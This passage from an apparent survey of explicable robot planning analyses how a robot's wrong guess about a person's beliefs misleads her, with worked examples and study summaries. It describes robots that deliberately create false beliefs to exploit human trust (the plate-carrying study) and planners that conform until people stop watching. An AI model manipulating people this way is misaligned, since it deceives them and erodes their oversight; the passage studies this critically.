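All of this assumes that people compare plans as the algorithm does. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using maps of a damaged building where rubble had blocked some paths and others had opened up. Because they supplied the maps, they knew what information each person had, so the second-order error was effectively zero.

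In one study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. The 12 people who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference, including those irrelevant to the route. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. People therefore showed the algorithm's built-in preference for short explanations only when the researchers asked for it. The maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so people might be more selective when explaining a complicated system.

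Some of these explainers also left out facts that the teammate could work out from watching. If your map shows a corridor blocked by rubble and a robot drives down it, you can conclude that the rubble has gone. An agent that explains a plan after carrying it out may therefore tell people what they have already learned from watching it.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for one usually reached the right conclusion, which is good evidence that people can understand explanations in this form. But the theory was much less successful at predicting who would ask. When the route was already the best one on their own map, people still requested an explanation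 about a third of the time. When it was not, and they therefore needed an explanation according to the theory, they didn't request one around 40 per cent of the time.

Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the unnecessary requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes. They think the missing requests probably reflect limits in both people's ability to reason about the maps and the theory. The basic algorithm assumes that a person can find the best plan as reliably as the agent can. Because people can't, an agent may know exactly which facts a person has and still misjudge what that person thinks of its plan. The agent also can't be sure that a person who asks for an explanation has a misconception, or that a person who doesn't ask understands the plan.

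### What Ana may conclude

On a day when the detour takes four extra steps, the delivery robot goes through the mud. It thinks Ana puts the cost of mud at 5, so in the guessed model the direct route costs 1 more than the detour and the plan looks wrong. The search finds that a single change, lowering the cost of mud from 5 to 3, makes the plan optimal.

If the robot then said "my penalty for mud is 3", Ana would learn nothing new about the penalty, though she might realise that the robot had misjudged her, which would be useful to know. But suppose the robot says, more naturally, that it doesn't always avoid mud. Ana never thought it did. People usually assume that a remark has some purpose, so she may conclude that the robot is correcting her and that its penalty is less than 3.

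How far her belief moves depends on how well she thinks the robot understands her. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the penalty is 3 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1. If it were 1, the robot would have reason to make the remark whether it knew her belief or overestimated it. If it is 3, the robot would make the remark only if it had misjudged her. Let e be the probability she gives to the robot having misjudged her. By Bayes' rule, her probability for a penalty of 1 after the remark is

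0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9e).

| Ana's probability that the robot has misjudged her (e) | Her probability that mud costs 1, after the remark |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% (no change) |

So the remark misleads Ana most if she trusts the robot to know what she thinks. She had no misconception before, but if she comes to believe that the penalty is 1, she will expect the robot to go through the mud even when the detour takes only two extra steps, when in fact it will take the detour.

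The robot also cannot detect this from its own records. It expected the remark to lower her belief from 5 to 3, so its guess of her belief is now 3, the same as the true penalty. In the notation of the first section, g − m = (p − m) + (g − p) becomes 0 = −2 + 2. Her error and the robot's error cancel, so the robot finds nothing left to correct.

Ana could also have the opposite reaction. She might wonder why the robot would deny going to great lengths to avoid mud unless there was some truth in it, and start to suspect that the denial is false. Psychologists have studied this second reaction directly, although with news stories and trivia rather than robots.

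### Experiments on denying what nobody believed

A denial backfires if it makes people more inclined to believe the thing denied. Autry and Duarte (2021), in *Correcting the unknown*, tested whether this happens when people have not already heard the claim. Participants read passages that either did or did not contain a false detail, such as that a man had seen a blue car. Later, the passage said that the car was not blue, said that it was red, or made a neutral statement about it. When participants read a single passage, those who saw only the denial relied on the false detail significantly more than those who saw neither the claim nor the denial. In a second experiment with six passages, the difference was not significant.

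Autry and Duarte call a denial "licensed" if it rejects something that the listener has already heard or could easily have supposed. They argue that an unlicensed denial takes more mental processing and so leaves the false idea more firmly in memory. An agent with a second-order error is likely to produce unlicensed denials, because it rejects an idea that the listener never had.

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) had already looked for the effect in three experiments with a total of 1,718 people. They chose six false claims that few people had heard. Some participants saw each claim only in a fact-check that marked it "FALSE" with a red cross, while others saw nothing. The researchers then used questions to measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, how far people's reasoning agreed with the claims.

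The first experiment found a small backfire after a week. People who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 on average and people who had seen nothing scored 5.06, a difference that accounted for about 1.4 per cent of the variation in scores. When the researchers asked directly whether people believed the claims, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The effect on reasoning did not appear in either of the other experiments, including one in which some participants had to remember a complicated pattern of dots while they read.

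By Autry and Duarte's standard, however, these fact-checks were licensed, because they stated the claim before rejecting it. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) therefore ran three more experiments, with 1,156 people, using plain denials of things readers had not heard (*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*). In one news report, a football club's chairman said a player's absence "was not due to a failed drug test", although nobody had mentioned drugs. The table compares how much people relied on a claim after seeing only a denial with how much they relied on it after seeing neither the claim nor a denial.

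| Experiment | Effect of the denial alone |
|---|---|
| Autry and Duarte, one passage | Significantly higher reliance |
| Autry and Duarte, six passages | No significant difference |
| Ecker and colleagues, first | 0.34 points higher after a week |
| Ecker and colleagues, second | 1.36 points lower at once; no difference after a week |
| Ecker and colleagues, third | 0.37 points lower after a week; no difference for people who had a hard memory task |
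| Prike and colleagues, first | No significant difference |
| Prike and colleagues, second | 0.48 standard deviations lower at once; no difference after a week |
| Prike and colleagues, third, believable denials | 0.47 standard deviations lower on rating scales; no significant difference in written answers |
| Prike and colleagues, third, doubtful denials | No difference on rating scales; significantly higher in written answers |

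Together, the results suggest that an unnecessary denial rarely plants the belief it denies. It often has the intended effect, but only for a short time. Prike and colleagues suggest that the original finding may have been a false positive. They also think the passages may have been peculiar. One mentioned a big table that turned out not to be square, though no table had come up before. A reader might reasonably assume that the writer had a reason to mention square tables. But Prike and colleagues did not vary how odd the denials seemed, so this explanation remains a guess.

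Doubtful denials are probably the most relevant for an agent that explains itself. In one report that participants read, a city spokesperson said that a budget deficit was not due to the cost of a stadium. One participant wrote that it wasn't due to the stadium according to officials, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". Written answers rarely mention an idea the reader hasn't come across, so scores on this measure start near zero and can only rise, which makes it prone to false alarms. Even so, it is reasonable to react this way to a speaker with something to hide, and an agent that explains its own behaviour is also talking about itself. If a workplace assistant assured a user, unprompted, that it doesn't pass conversations on to her manager, she might wonder for the first time whether it does.

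The readers in these experiments had little or no prior knowledge of the claims, whereas Ana already has a correct belief, which may be harder to shift. The researchers also measured only how far people relied on the denied claim, so they would have counted someone as corrected even if that person moved too far the other way, as Ana does when she concludes that mud costs the robot only 1. The results are therefore reassuring about whether Ana would come to rely on the denied claim, but they don't show how likely she is to overcorrect.

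### Showing everyone the usual mistake

Agents can also answer a misconception by demonstrating it. In a student thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) took this idea from mathematics teaching, where pupils sometimes learn by explaining what is wrong with an incorrect solution. The thesis builds on Lee and colleagues' teaching method, in which people watch a robot's routes and then predict new ones.

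Narayan looked through participants' wrong answers from that earlier study. If most of the wrong answers to a question showed the same route, that route became the example. If not, Narayan looked for a mistaken belief that could account for most of them. In one question, people had sent the robot through mud because they thought crossing it carried a smaller penalty than two ordinary steps, when the best route avoided it. New participants then saw these routes, explained the error and drew the correct route. They all saw the errors that had been most common among other people, whether or not they would have made them, so the teaching in effect used a default guess about the learner.

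Of the 39 participants, 12 saw the erroneous examples, 13 explained their own answers in words and 14 did neither. Each learned about two simulated robots, a taxi and one that could ride a skateboard. The researcher disguised features such as mud as coloured shapes so that people could not rely on what they already thought about mud.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they predicted the best route, either straight after the lesson (p = 0.53) or a day or so later (p = 0.87), or in how much they felt the questions had improved their understanding (p = 0.25). The thesis's abstract suggests better retention based on trends that were also not significant, among the 30 people who came back for the later test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people in each group and perhaps 40, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

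Narayan had expected the examples to raise people's ratings of their own understanding, and conjectures that they may have confused participants by contradicting what they believed. That would fit a learner who had the right idea and then had to explain a mistake she would never have made, but the analysis did not separate learners who shared the error from those who did not. A study could test this by first asking people to predict the route and then showing the common error to a random half of them.

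Two coders sorted all 363 written explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, for instance that a detour to a green shape was not worth the extra distance. Four mostly restated the task, three mostly described how confident or confused they were, two copied routes they had seen before, and one fitted none of these groups. The people who reasoned about rewards and costs generally predicted the robots' routes better, although the other groups are too small for a firm comparison.

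Narayan takes this as support for the usual assumption that people learn about a robot by working out its rewards and costs. The result supports that assumption for the majority, but 10 of the 25 people reasoned mainly in some other way. Someone who copies earlier routes, for example, may have no number in mind for the cost of mud. If the robot tells a person with no number in mind that the cost is 3 and not 5, it is correcting a belief they do not hold.

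## Behaviour that meets expectations the person does not hold

An agent that thinks its plan will surprise somebody can change the plan instead of explaining it. In explicable planning, the agent estimates what the person expects and moves its behaviour closer to that, accepting a less efficient plan. If the estimate is wrong, the agent loses efficiency for nothing, and the adjusted behaviour may itself surprise the person.

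### How explicable planning works

Sreedharan and colleagues set out the general method in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. With the guess written in explicitly, it has four steps:

1. Take the agent's guess at the person's model, M̃^R_h, and find the cheapest plans in it. The agent assumes that the person expects one of these.
2. Find plans that the agent can really carry out, using its own model, M^R.
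3. Measure how far each of them is from the nearest expected plan.
4. Choose the one with the lowest total of task cost and distance.

In symbols, the agent looks for the plan π that minimises

C(π, M^R) + λ × D(π, Π̃).

C(π, M^R) is the cost of plan π to the agent, Π̃ is the set of expected plans from step 1, and D(π, Π̃) is the distance from π to the nearest of them. The weight λ sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to come one unit closer to the expected behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues allow any function that rises with distance, and a fixed weight is the simplest. The agent needs both models because the person may expect something impossible or something with far too high a cost.

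The simplest distance is the difference in cost between the agent's plan and the best plan, both measured in the guessed model. Other measures compare which actions the two plans share, how one action makes the next possible, or the situations the plans pass through. An agent can also do without a full model of the person. People label each step of some example plans with the task they think it serves, and the agent learns to predict the labels for new plans. It treats a step as inexplicable if it predicts no label for it. This still involves a guess about the person, since the labels come from whoever labelled the examples.

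The search is harder than it looks from the formula, because a plan can seem fine until its last step. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks in a space on its left and switches on its left indicator. Other drivers expect the first two actions, but the third makes no sense to them. The researchers' algorithm therefore keeps searching after it has found one acceptable plan.

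### The cost of one detour

On a day when the detour takes four extra steps, the delivery robot would normally go through the mud, because the mud has a cost of 3 and the detour a cost of 4. But it thinks Ana puts the cost of mud at 5, so in the guessed model the detour's cost is lower by 1. If λ is 2, the robot calculates the scores in the third column, while a robot with the right guess would calculate those in the last.

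| Route | Cost to the robot | Score with the wrong guess (mud costs 5) | Score with the right guess (mud costs 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 3 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 |
| Round by the detour | 4 | 4 + 2 × 0 = 4 | 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 |

The robot takes the detour, which has a cost 1 higher than necessary and surprises Ana, who expected it to go through the mud. It would do the same for any λ greater than 1. A larger error can lead to more waste: if the robot thought that Ana put the cost at 9, it would also take six-step detours, each of which wastes 3. It still would not take an eight-step one, because λ limits how much extra cost it will accept to meet her supposed expectations.

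Ana may lose out as well. On the few days when she uses the noisy lane on the detour, she expects it to be empty, and she loses 3 if she has to wait for the robot to pass. The formula leaves this out because it treats her only as an observer. Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019), in *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, extended the method to people who act alongside the robot, where each side's behaviour can affect the other's. Their planner's joint plans scored about as well for explicability as a human plan, and better than those of a standard planner that ignored expectations. However, if such a planner guessed wrong about Ana, it could also mispredict where she will walk.

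### Conforming to a real mistake

Ana's colleague Ben does believe that the penalty for mud is 5. If the robot knows this and takes the four-step detour, Ben sees what he expected. The robot again loses 1 by taking the detour, this time for a real benefit. But a robot with a penalty of 5 would also have taken the detour, so Ben keeps his misconception and now has some evidence for it. If the robot had gone through the mud, Ben would have been surprised and could have worked out that the penalty was no more than 4.

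Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, found this effect in an experiment with 60 people. Each participant saw one of three schedules, with 20 people per schedule, for a taxi that had to collect four guests and take them to a convention centre. Guests who were further away paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning, which led them to expect light traffic, but the traffic was heavy and the taxi had that information. Participants saw the schedule one pick-up at a time and said after each pick-up what they thought the traffic was like.

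| Schedule | Guests collected | Payoff | What people concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Two far, two near | 5.2 | Mixed views |
| Explicable | Four far | −2.4 | Light traffic (false) |
| Active explicable | One far, three near | 4.2 | Heavy traffic (true) |

The explicable schedule matched what people expected, but it lost money and left them with the wrong idea about the traffic. The optimal schedule earned the most but confused people, because its choices seemed to support opposite conclusions. So doing what is best for the task doesn't always teach people why it is best.

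Hanni and Zhang's alternative, active explicable planning, accounts for the person learning while watching. The planner estimates how each action will change the person's beliefs, and judges the next action against the updated expectations. It scores a plan by the average probability that each step fits what the person expects at that point, minus a weight times the plan's cost. In the experiment, the planner's schedule gave up 1.0 of the optimal payoff to get the true message across. People also reported a lower workload with this schedule than with the optimal one (p = 0.016), but its advantage over the explicable schedule was less certain (p = 0.064).

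The method doesn't always lead people to the exact truth. In another of Hanni and Zhang's examples, a robot has to fetch valuables from a burning building. It avoids long corridors near the fire but can safely use a short one. Someone who sees it avoid a long corridor may conclude that it avoids fire altogether, so the planner makes it avoid the short corridor too. The robot then goes slightly out of its way to meet an overly broad expectation that its own first detour created.

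Active planning allows the person's beliefs to change, but it still needs a good starting guess about them and a good theory of how people learn. It also assumes that the agent's true model and the person's model are both on a known list. In the taxi experiment, the researchers created the initial belief themselves and then asked participants to confirm it. In a separate simulation with 16 candidate models, the predicted belief moved slowly towards the true model, even with up to 40 per cent noise in the observations. This shows that the simulated observer learned, but real people may not, as Vafa and colleagues found with language models.

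### When odd behaviour changes a belief and when it destroys confidence

Ana's case differs from Ben's because the detour gives her a reason to abandon a correct belief. Whether she does depends on what else she thinks might be true. In 2021, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed a way to calculate this in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. They assume that the person has several possible models of the agent, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. They also include a model, M⁰, for the possibility that none of the others is right. M⁰ starts with a low probability and treats every behaviour as equally likely, as if the agent acted at random.

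A behaviour is explicable, in this account, to the extent that the person can still explain it with one of the models she had in mind:

explicability of τ ∝ 1 − P(M⁰ | τ),

where τ is the behaviour she has seen so far.

Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a model in which mud costs the robot 3, 9 per cent to one in which it costs 5, and 1 per cent to M⁰. The robot can go through the mud, take a four-step detour or take a loop that adds ten steps. Ana expects it to prefer lower-cost routes but not to be perfectly consistent, so under each of the first two models the probability of a route is proportional to e^(−cost). Under M⁰, each of the three routes has a probability of one third.

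| What Ana sees | Her probability that mud costs 3 | Her probability that mud costs 5 | Her probability that neither model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Through the mud | 96% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Four-step detour | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Ten-step loop | 15% | 4% | 81% |

The detour is mildly odd if the robot's penalty for mud is 3 and quite normal if it is 5, so it moves Ana's belief from 3 to 5. The loop makes no sense under either model, so she loses confidence in both and concludes that she doesn't understand the robot. In general, odd behaviour shifts a person's belief towards another explanation if that explanation fits the behaviour well. The person loses confidence in all their explanations when each makes the behaviour so unlikely that even random choice, which they hardly believed in, accounts for it better.

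The account also shows why a planner might overlook the harm to Ana. After the detour, the explicability score is still 99 per cent, because she can explain what she saw. The score does not depend on whether her explanation is true. Legibility, another measure from the same paper, is the probability she gives to the true value, and it falls from 90 to 78 per cent. An agent that monitored only explicability would record the detour as a success.

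How far Ana's belief moves depends on how consistent she thinks the robot is. If she expects it to choose the lower-cost route almost every time (with route probabilities proportional to e^(−5 × cost)), the same detour raises her probability for a cost of 5 from 9 to 91 per cent. If she expects the same consistency but has never considered that mud might cost 5, her probability for M⁰ rises from 1 to 33 per cent. A person who trusts the robot to optimise precisely can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from one detour, or start to doubt that she understands the robot at all, while someone who expects it to be a bit erratic will mostly disregard the detour.

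Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot to illustrate a loss of confidence. The robot's manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. Older methods for signalling a goal might send it on a long, winding route that makes no sense for mail and only slightly more sense for coffee. The manager would choose coffee if those were the only two options, but with M⁰ also available, she may decide that the robot is doing something else or has broken down.

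Sreedharan and colleagues did not test these predictions on people in the paper. They also assume that the person has no expectations about whether the agent is modelling her, which excludes one way Ana could avoid the problem. If Ana knew that the robot tried to act as people expected, she could treat the detour as a sign of what it thought she believed, rather than of how much mud hinders it. They acknowledge that people who know this may be more tolerant of inefficient behaviour, but that it adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs.

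They also observe that explicable behaviour can amount to a white lie, since it supports a false picture of the agent to make the interaction easier. This fits Ben, who has such a picture. Ana does not, yet the robot tells her the same lie when she would have been happier with the truth. They suggest a restriction that would help here, in which the agent could choose only among plans that are optimal in its own model, and pick whichever is closest to what the person expects. On Ana's four-step day the muddy route is the only optimal plan, so the robot would take it whatever it thought she believed. Under this rule a wrong guess can never make the robot choose a worse plan by its own model, although people like Ben will be surprised more often.

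### Choosing between conforming and explaining

Conforming can be very expensive, and explaining takes time and attention, so some planners choose between them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe an algorithm called MEGA that looks for a plan and an explanation together. The plan must be optimal in the guessed model once the person has heard the explanation. Among the combinations that satisfy this condition, the algorithm picks the one with the lowest value of

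|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)).

Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost over the agent's best plan, and α is the weight on that extra cost. As α increases, the agent shifts from conforming to the person's expectations towards explaining its behaviour.

In their example, a robot has to take a photograph inside a damaged building while a commander follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has blocked the route the commander expects. The robot can take its best route and explain three changes to the map, or it can slowly clear some rubble and explain only one. Even the second option needs an explanation, because the robot can't do exactly what the commander expects.

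They tested the trade-off in a game with 27 people, probably the same commander study as in the previous section. The routes had the following averages, although they did not all come from the same maps:

| Type of route | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | None |

The routes people expected therefore had almost three times the cost of the best route, but people asked for explanations of them less often. Balanced routes needed shorter explanations than optimal ones, but people asked about both roughly as often, since both looked wrong on their maps. Some people asked much more than others, and the responses seemed to form two groups, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

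The algorithm relies on the robot knowing what the person believes, as it did in this study. If the robot's guess is wrong, every option the algorithm compares may be a mistake. On Ana's four-step day, the robot can take the detour and say nothing, which scores α, or go through the mud and explain that mud costs 3, which scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the robot takes the needless detour if α is below 1 and gives the needless explanation if α is above 1. The right choice is to go through the mud and say nothing, which would score 0. The algorithm excludes this option because the muddy route would still look like a mistake in the guessed model.

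*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) takes the combination further by treating explanations as actions in the plan, with their own action costs. Ordinary actions can then also serve as explanations. If the commander thinks a door is locked and watches the robot open it, the robot doesn't need to say that the door was unlocked.

In their worked example, the robot's best route costs 80 and needs two explanations, while a route through the door costs 100 and needs one. The robot takes the best route when each explanation costs 1. When each costs 100, it goes through the door, which adds 20 to the cost of the route. When the researchers replaced the requirement that the plan look optimal with a penalty for plans that don't, the robot went through the door and gave no explanations.

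The method requires the robot to know everything the commander believes about the task, and the paper reports no new experiment with people. Suppose the commander had already updated her map, but the robot thought she still had the old one. If each explanation had a cost of 100, the robot would take the longer route and tell her about a blocked path she had already marked, for a total cost of 200. She would have accepted the route with a cost of 80, and the robot would not have needed to explain it.

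Another way to conform is to change the surroundings so that people expect what the robot was going to do anyway. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a robot waiter that can't fit between two tables, although customers expect it to take that route. Two barriers would make it obvious that the robot has to go round. This depends less on knowing each customer's beliefs, because anybody can see a barrier. But somebody has to pay for the barriers, so they are likely to be worthwhile only if the robot does the same job many times.

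### Conforming until people trust the robot

A robot that works with the same person repeatedly could do as she expects at first, then switch to its own best plans once she trusts it enough to stop checking. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that works this way. It divides trust into four levels and assumes that a plan that fully matches her expectations always raises trust by one level, until trust reaches the top level. An unexpected plan may lower trust if she is watching, but if she isn't watching and the robot succeeds, trust still rises.

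In a test of the planner, 79 people, mostly students, each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could either watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or label images for extra points. Their map differed from the robot's, so its best routes looked wrong to them. The trust-aware robot took the route they expected at the two lower levels of trust and its own best route at the two higher ones.

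| Robot's strategy | People assigned | Average trust in the last round (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 0.74 |
| Expected or best route at random | 20 | 0.55 |
| Always its best route | 17 | 0.39 |

The other 18 people had a robot that always took the expected route. Their trust rose faster than trust in the trust-aware robot, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). Before the analysis, the researchers excluded people who had watched for three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. This is reasonable, but it may have removed some of the people who trusted the robot most.

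The total cost, including people's time spent watching, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always conformed. Much of the difference probably comes from a single task, in which the expected route cost the robot 500 and its best route cost 19. In the other three tasks, conforming added only 2, 6 or 9 to the cost. The published statistics are also inconsistent. With the standard deviation given for the second group, 4,044.63, the t value should be below 4, but the paper reports 9.63. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is a poor guide to other tasks.

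The planner assumes that the robot knows what the person expects and how much she trusts it. This was true in the experiment because the researchers had drawn the maps and gave people a trust questionnaire after every round. The planner also assumes that the robot's own model of the task is correct, since encouraging people to stop watching a robot that might fail would be dangerous.

A wrong guess would do the most damage at the start. The researchers estimated from data on the other three groups that people watched 72 per cent of the time at the lowest level of trust and 23 per cent at the highest. If the delivery robot used this strategy with Ana, it would take its needless detours while she was most likely to be watching, and its sensible routes once she had mostly stopped.

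### Robots that gain from being trusted

In all these cases the robot misleads people by accident or to make things easier for them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show that a robot can also profit from it. They consider robots whose goals differ from the person's, and compare four ways in which such a robot could model her:

- She already knows the robot's goals.
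- The robot can teach her to believe anything about its goals.
- She is rational, and realises that the robot may be acting to influence her.
- She is trusting, and learns from the robot's actions as if it had no such motive.

In the example, a robot and a person are setting a table. Both want as many plates on it as possible, but each would prefer the other to carry them. There are two turns, and either can carry up to two plates in a turn, but they can't carry at the same time. Each scores one point per plate, minus a penalty for carrying. The penalty is the square of the number of plates carried in a turn, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

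If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot brings two plates on each turn. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 and she scores 4. With a trusting person, the robot brings one plate on the first turn. She concludes that carrying must be hard for it and brings two plates herself on the second. The robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, she scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the table gets three plates instead of four. If she first thought every cost factor from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, her average estimate of the robot's factor is now two thirds, more than three times the true value.

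Even if she is rational, the robot can get her to carry the plates if she begins with the same open mind. It fails only if she was already confident that carrying was easy for it, and a trusting person with the same confidence gives in anyway.

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in assistive robots, whose users may become too dependent on help. In their user study, a robot that modelled people as trusting led them to become more involved. Unlike Ana's robot, the plate-carrying robot has an accurate model of the person's beliefs and uses it to create a misconception.

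The strategy also depends on the guess being right. Suppose the robot assumes the person is trusting, but she is rational and already confident that carrying is easy for it. The robot brings one plate and waits for her to fetch the rest. She is not convinced, and leaves the second turn to the robot. The table ends up with one plate. The robot scores 0.8 and she scores 1, and both would have scored higher if the robot had carried the plates.

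## How a false guess can make itself true

Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot creates a false belief on purpose, but an agent can also do this by accident if it acts on a wrong guess. If the delivery robot keeps taking detours because it wrongly thinks Ana expects them, she may come to expect them. In this self-fulfilling loop, acting on a false guess changes the person's belief until the guess becomes true.

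### Three detours

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Ana is fairly sure, but not certain, that mud costs the robot 3. She gives costs of 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent. She also thinks the robot usually picks the lower-cost route without being perfectly consistent. If the true cost of mud is m, she expects it to take a four-step detour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(4 − m)).

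This comes to 5 per cent if mud costs 1, 27 per cent if it costs 3 and 73 per cent if it costs 5. The robot thinks she believes 5 and tries to meet that expectation, so it takes the detour every time. Ana updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

| Detours Ana has seen | Her probability that mud costs 1 | Her probability that it costs 3 | Her probability that it costs 5 | Chance she gives to a detour next time |
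|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 29% |
| 1 | 2% | 73% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | Under 1% | 52% | 48% | 49% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 28% | 72% | 60% |

Before the first detour, Ana would have said that mud most likely costs the robot 3, but after the third, she would say 5. If the robot doesn't check its guess until then, it will find the guess correct and have no reason to suspect that she used to believe something else.

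Each detour multiplies Ana's odds in favour of 5 over 3 by e, or about 2.7. She started with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of 3, so three detours are enough to overturn them. If she had started at 99 to 1, it would have taken five detours. Each trip through the mud divides the odds in favour of 5 by e, so three trips would cancel the three detours. But the robot has no reason to make those trips while it thinks Ana expects detours, which she now does.

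Ana's arithmetic is correct, but she mistakenly treats the three detours as separate pieces of evidence about the robot's costs. The robot's guess about her caused all three.

### When the error dies out and when it grows

The robot in this example never revises its guess. A more general model lets both sides learn. Let r be the true value in the agent's own model, h the person's belief about that value, and g the agent's guess at her belief. (For the cost of mud, the first section called these m, p and g.) In each round, the agent behaves like an agent whose true value is

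s = r + k(g − r).

The person moves a fraction a of the way from her belief to s. The agent moves a fraction b of the way from its guess to the belief she held at the start of the round:

new h = h + a(s − h)

new g = g + b(h − g).

The number k measures how far the agent shifts its behaviour to match what it guesses the person believes about it. At k = 0, it ignores the guess and acts only on its own objectives. At k = 1, it behaves exactly as if that belief were true, and above 1 it exaggerates. An agent might exaggerate to make its behaviour easier to read or to leave a safety margin.

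For any a and b between 0 and 1, errors die out if k is at least 0 but below 1, persist if k is 1, and grow if k is above 1. To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose the agent's guess matches the person's belief, so that both are wrong by d. The agent's behaviour is then off by k × d, and her belief moves towards that value. This brings her closer to the truth if k is below 1 and takes her further from it if k is above 1, and the agent's guess follows her belief in both cases.

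The speed comes from writing the rules in terms of the two errors, x = h − r and y = g − r:

new x = (1 − a)x + ak × y

new y = b × x + (1 − b)y.

After a few rounds, both errors shrink or grow by a constant factor each time. That factor is the larger solution, λ, of

λ² − (2 − a − b)λ + (1 − a)(1 − b) − abk = 0,

and it equals 1 when k = 1. The next table starts Ana at the correct value of 3 and the robot's guess at 5, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Each cell gives Ana's belief first and the robot's guess second.

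| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00, 5.00 | 3.00, 5.00 | 3.00, 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.20, 4.40 | 3.40, 4.40 | 3.60, 4.40 |
| 5 | 3.35, 3.58 | 3.78, 3.84 | 4.27, 4.11 |
| 10 | 3.27, 3.36 | 3.80, 3.80 | 4.67, 4.42 |
| 20 | 3.13, 3.17 | 3.80, 3.80 | 5.83, 5.40 |

At k = 0.5, λ is 0.93, so the errors eventually halve about every ten rounds. Ana's belief still moves away from the truth at first, rising to 3.36 in the fourth round before it starts to fall. At k = 1.5, λ is 1.05 and the errors double about every 13 rounds. By round 20, Ana's belief is further from the truth than the robot's original guess was.

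At k = 1, Ana and the robot end up agreeing on 3.8. The quantity b × x + a × y stays the same from round to round in this case. If the person starts out right and the agent's guess is off by e, that quantity is ae at the start. At the end both errors have the same size, so it is (a + b) times that size. The permanent shared error is therefore

ae / (a + b),

which is 0.2 × 2 / 0.5 = 0.8 for Ana. The robot's original error of 2 has split into two parts: 1.2 disappeared because the robot learned from Ana, and 0.8 became her misconception. There is no second-order error left, so an agent that measured only the accuracy of its guess would count this as a complete success.

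The shared error depends on how fast Ana learns relative to the robot. If a were only 0.02, because Ana paid little attention to the robot, the two would settle at 3.13. If b were 0.02 and a were still 0.2, they would settle at 4.82. If a designer typed in the guess and the robot never revises it, b is 0 and the rule about k no longer applies. Ana's belief then moves to r + k(g − r) and stays there, which is 4 when k is 0.5 and 5 when k is 1.

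Ana may also learn about the robot from sources that the robot's guess does not affect, such as a manual or a colleague who programs it. If these sources move her a further fraction c of the way to the truth each round, the dividing line for k rises from 1 to 1 + c/a. With c = 0.05, the dividing line is 1.25, so at k = 1 the error fades instead of persisting, though it takes about 24 rounds to halve.

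A negative k describes an agent that pushes against its guess, like the robot that told Ana it doesn't always avoid mud. At k = −1, a robot with a guess of 5 gives her the impression that mud costs it 1. Her belief falls to 2.35 by the third round but is almost back to 3 by the tenth, because the robot learns from her that she didn't have the belief it was arguing against. In this model, the harm from needless corrections fades, unlike the harm from full conformity, but only if the robot checks what she believes after each remark instead of assuming that the remark worked.

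### What the loop model leaves out

The model treats the person's belief as one number that the agent can observe. In practice the agent can observe only her words and actions, which can mislead it in the ways described earlier. The model also keeps *a*, the rate at which she revises her belief, constant, although people usually revise their beliefs less as they become more confident. In that case the first few rounds would cause most of the damage, and later good behaviour would take longer to repair it.

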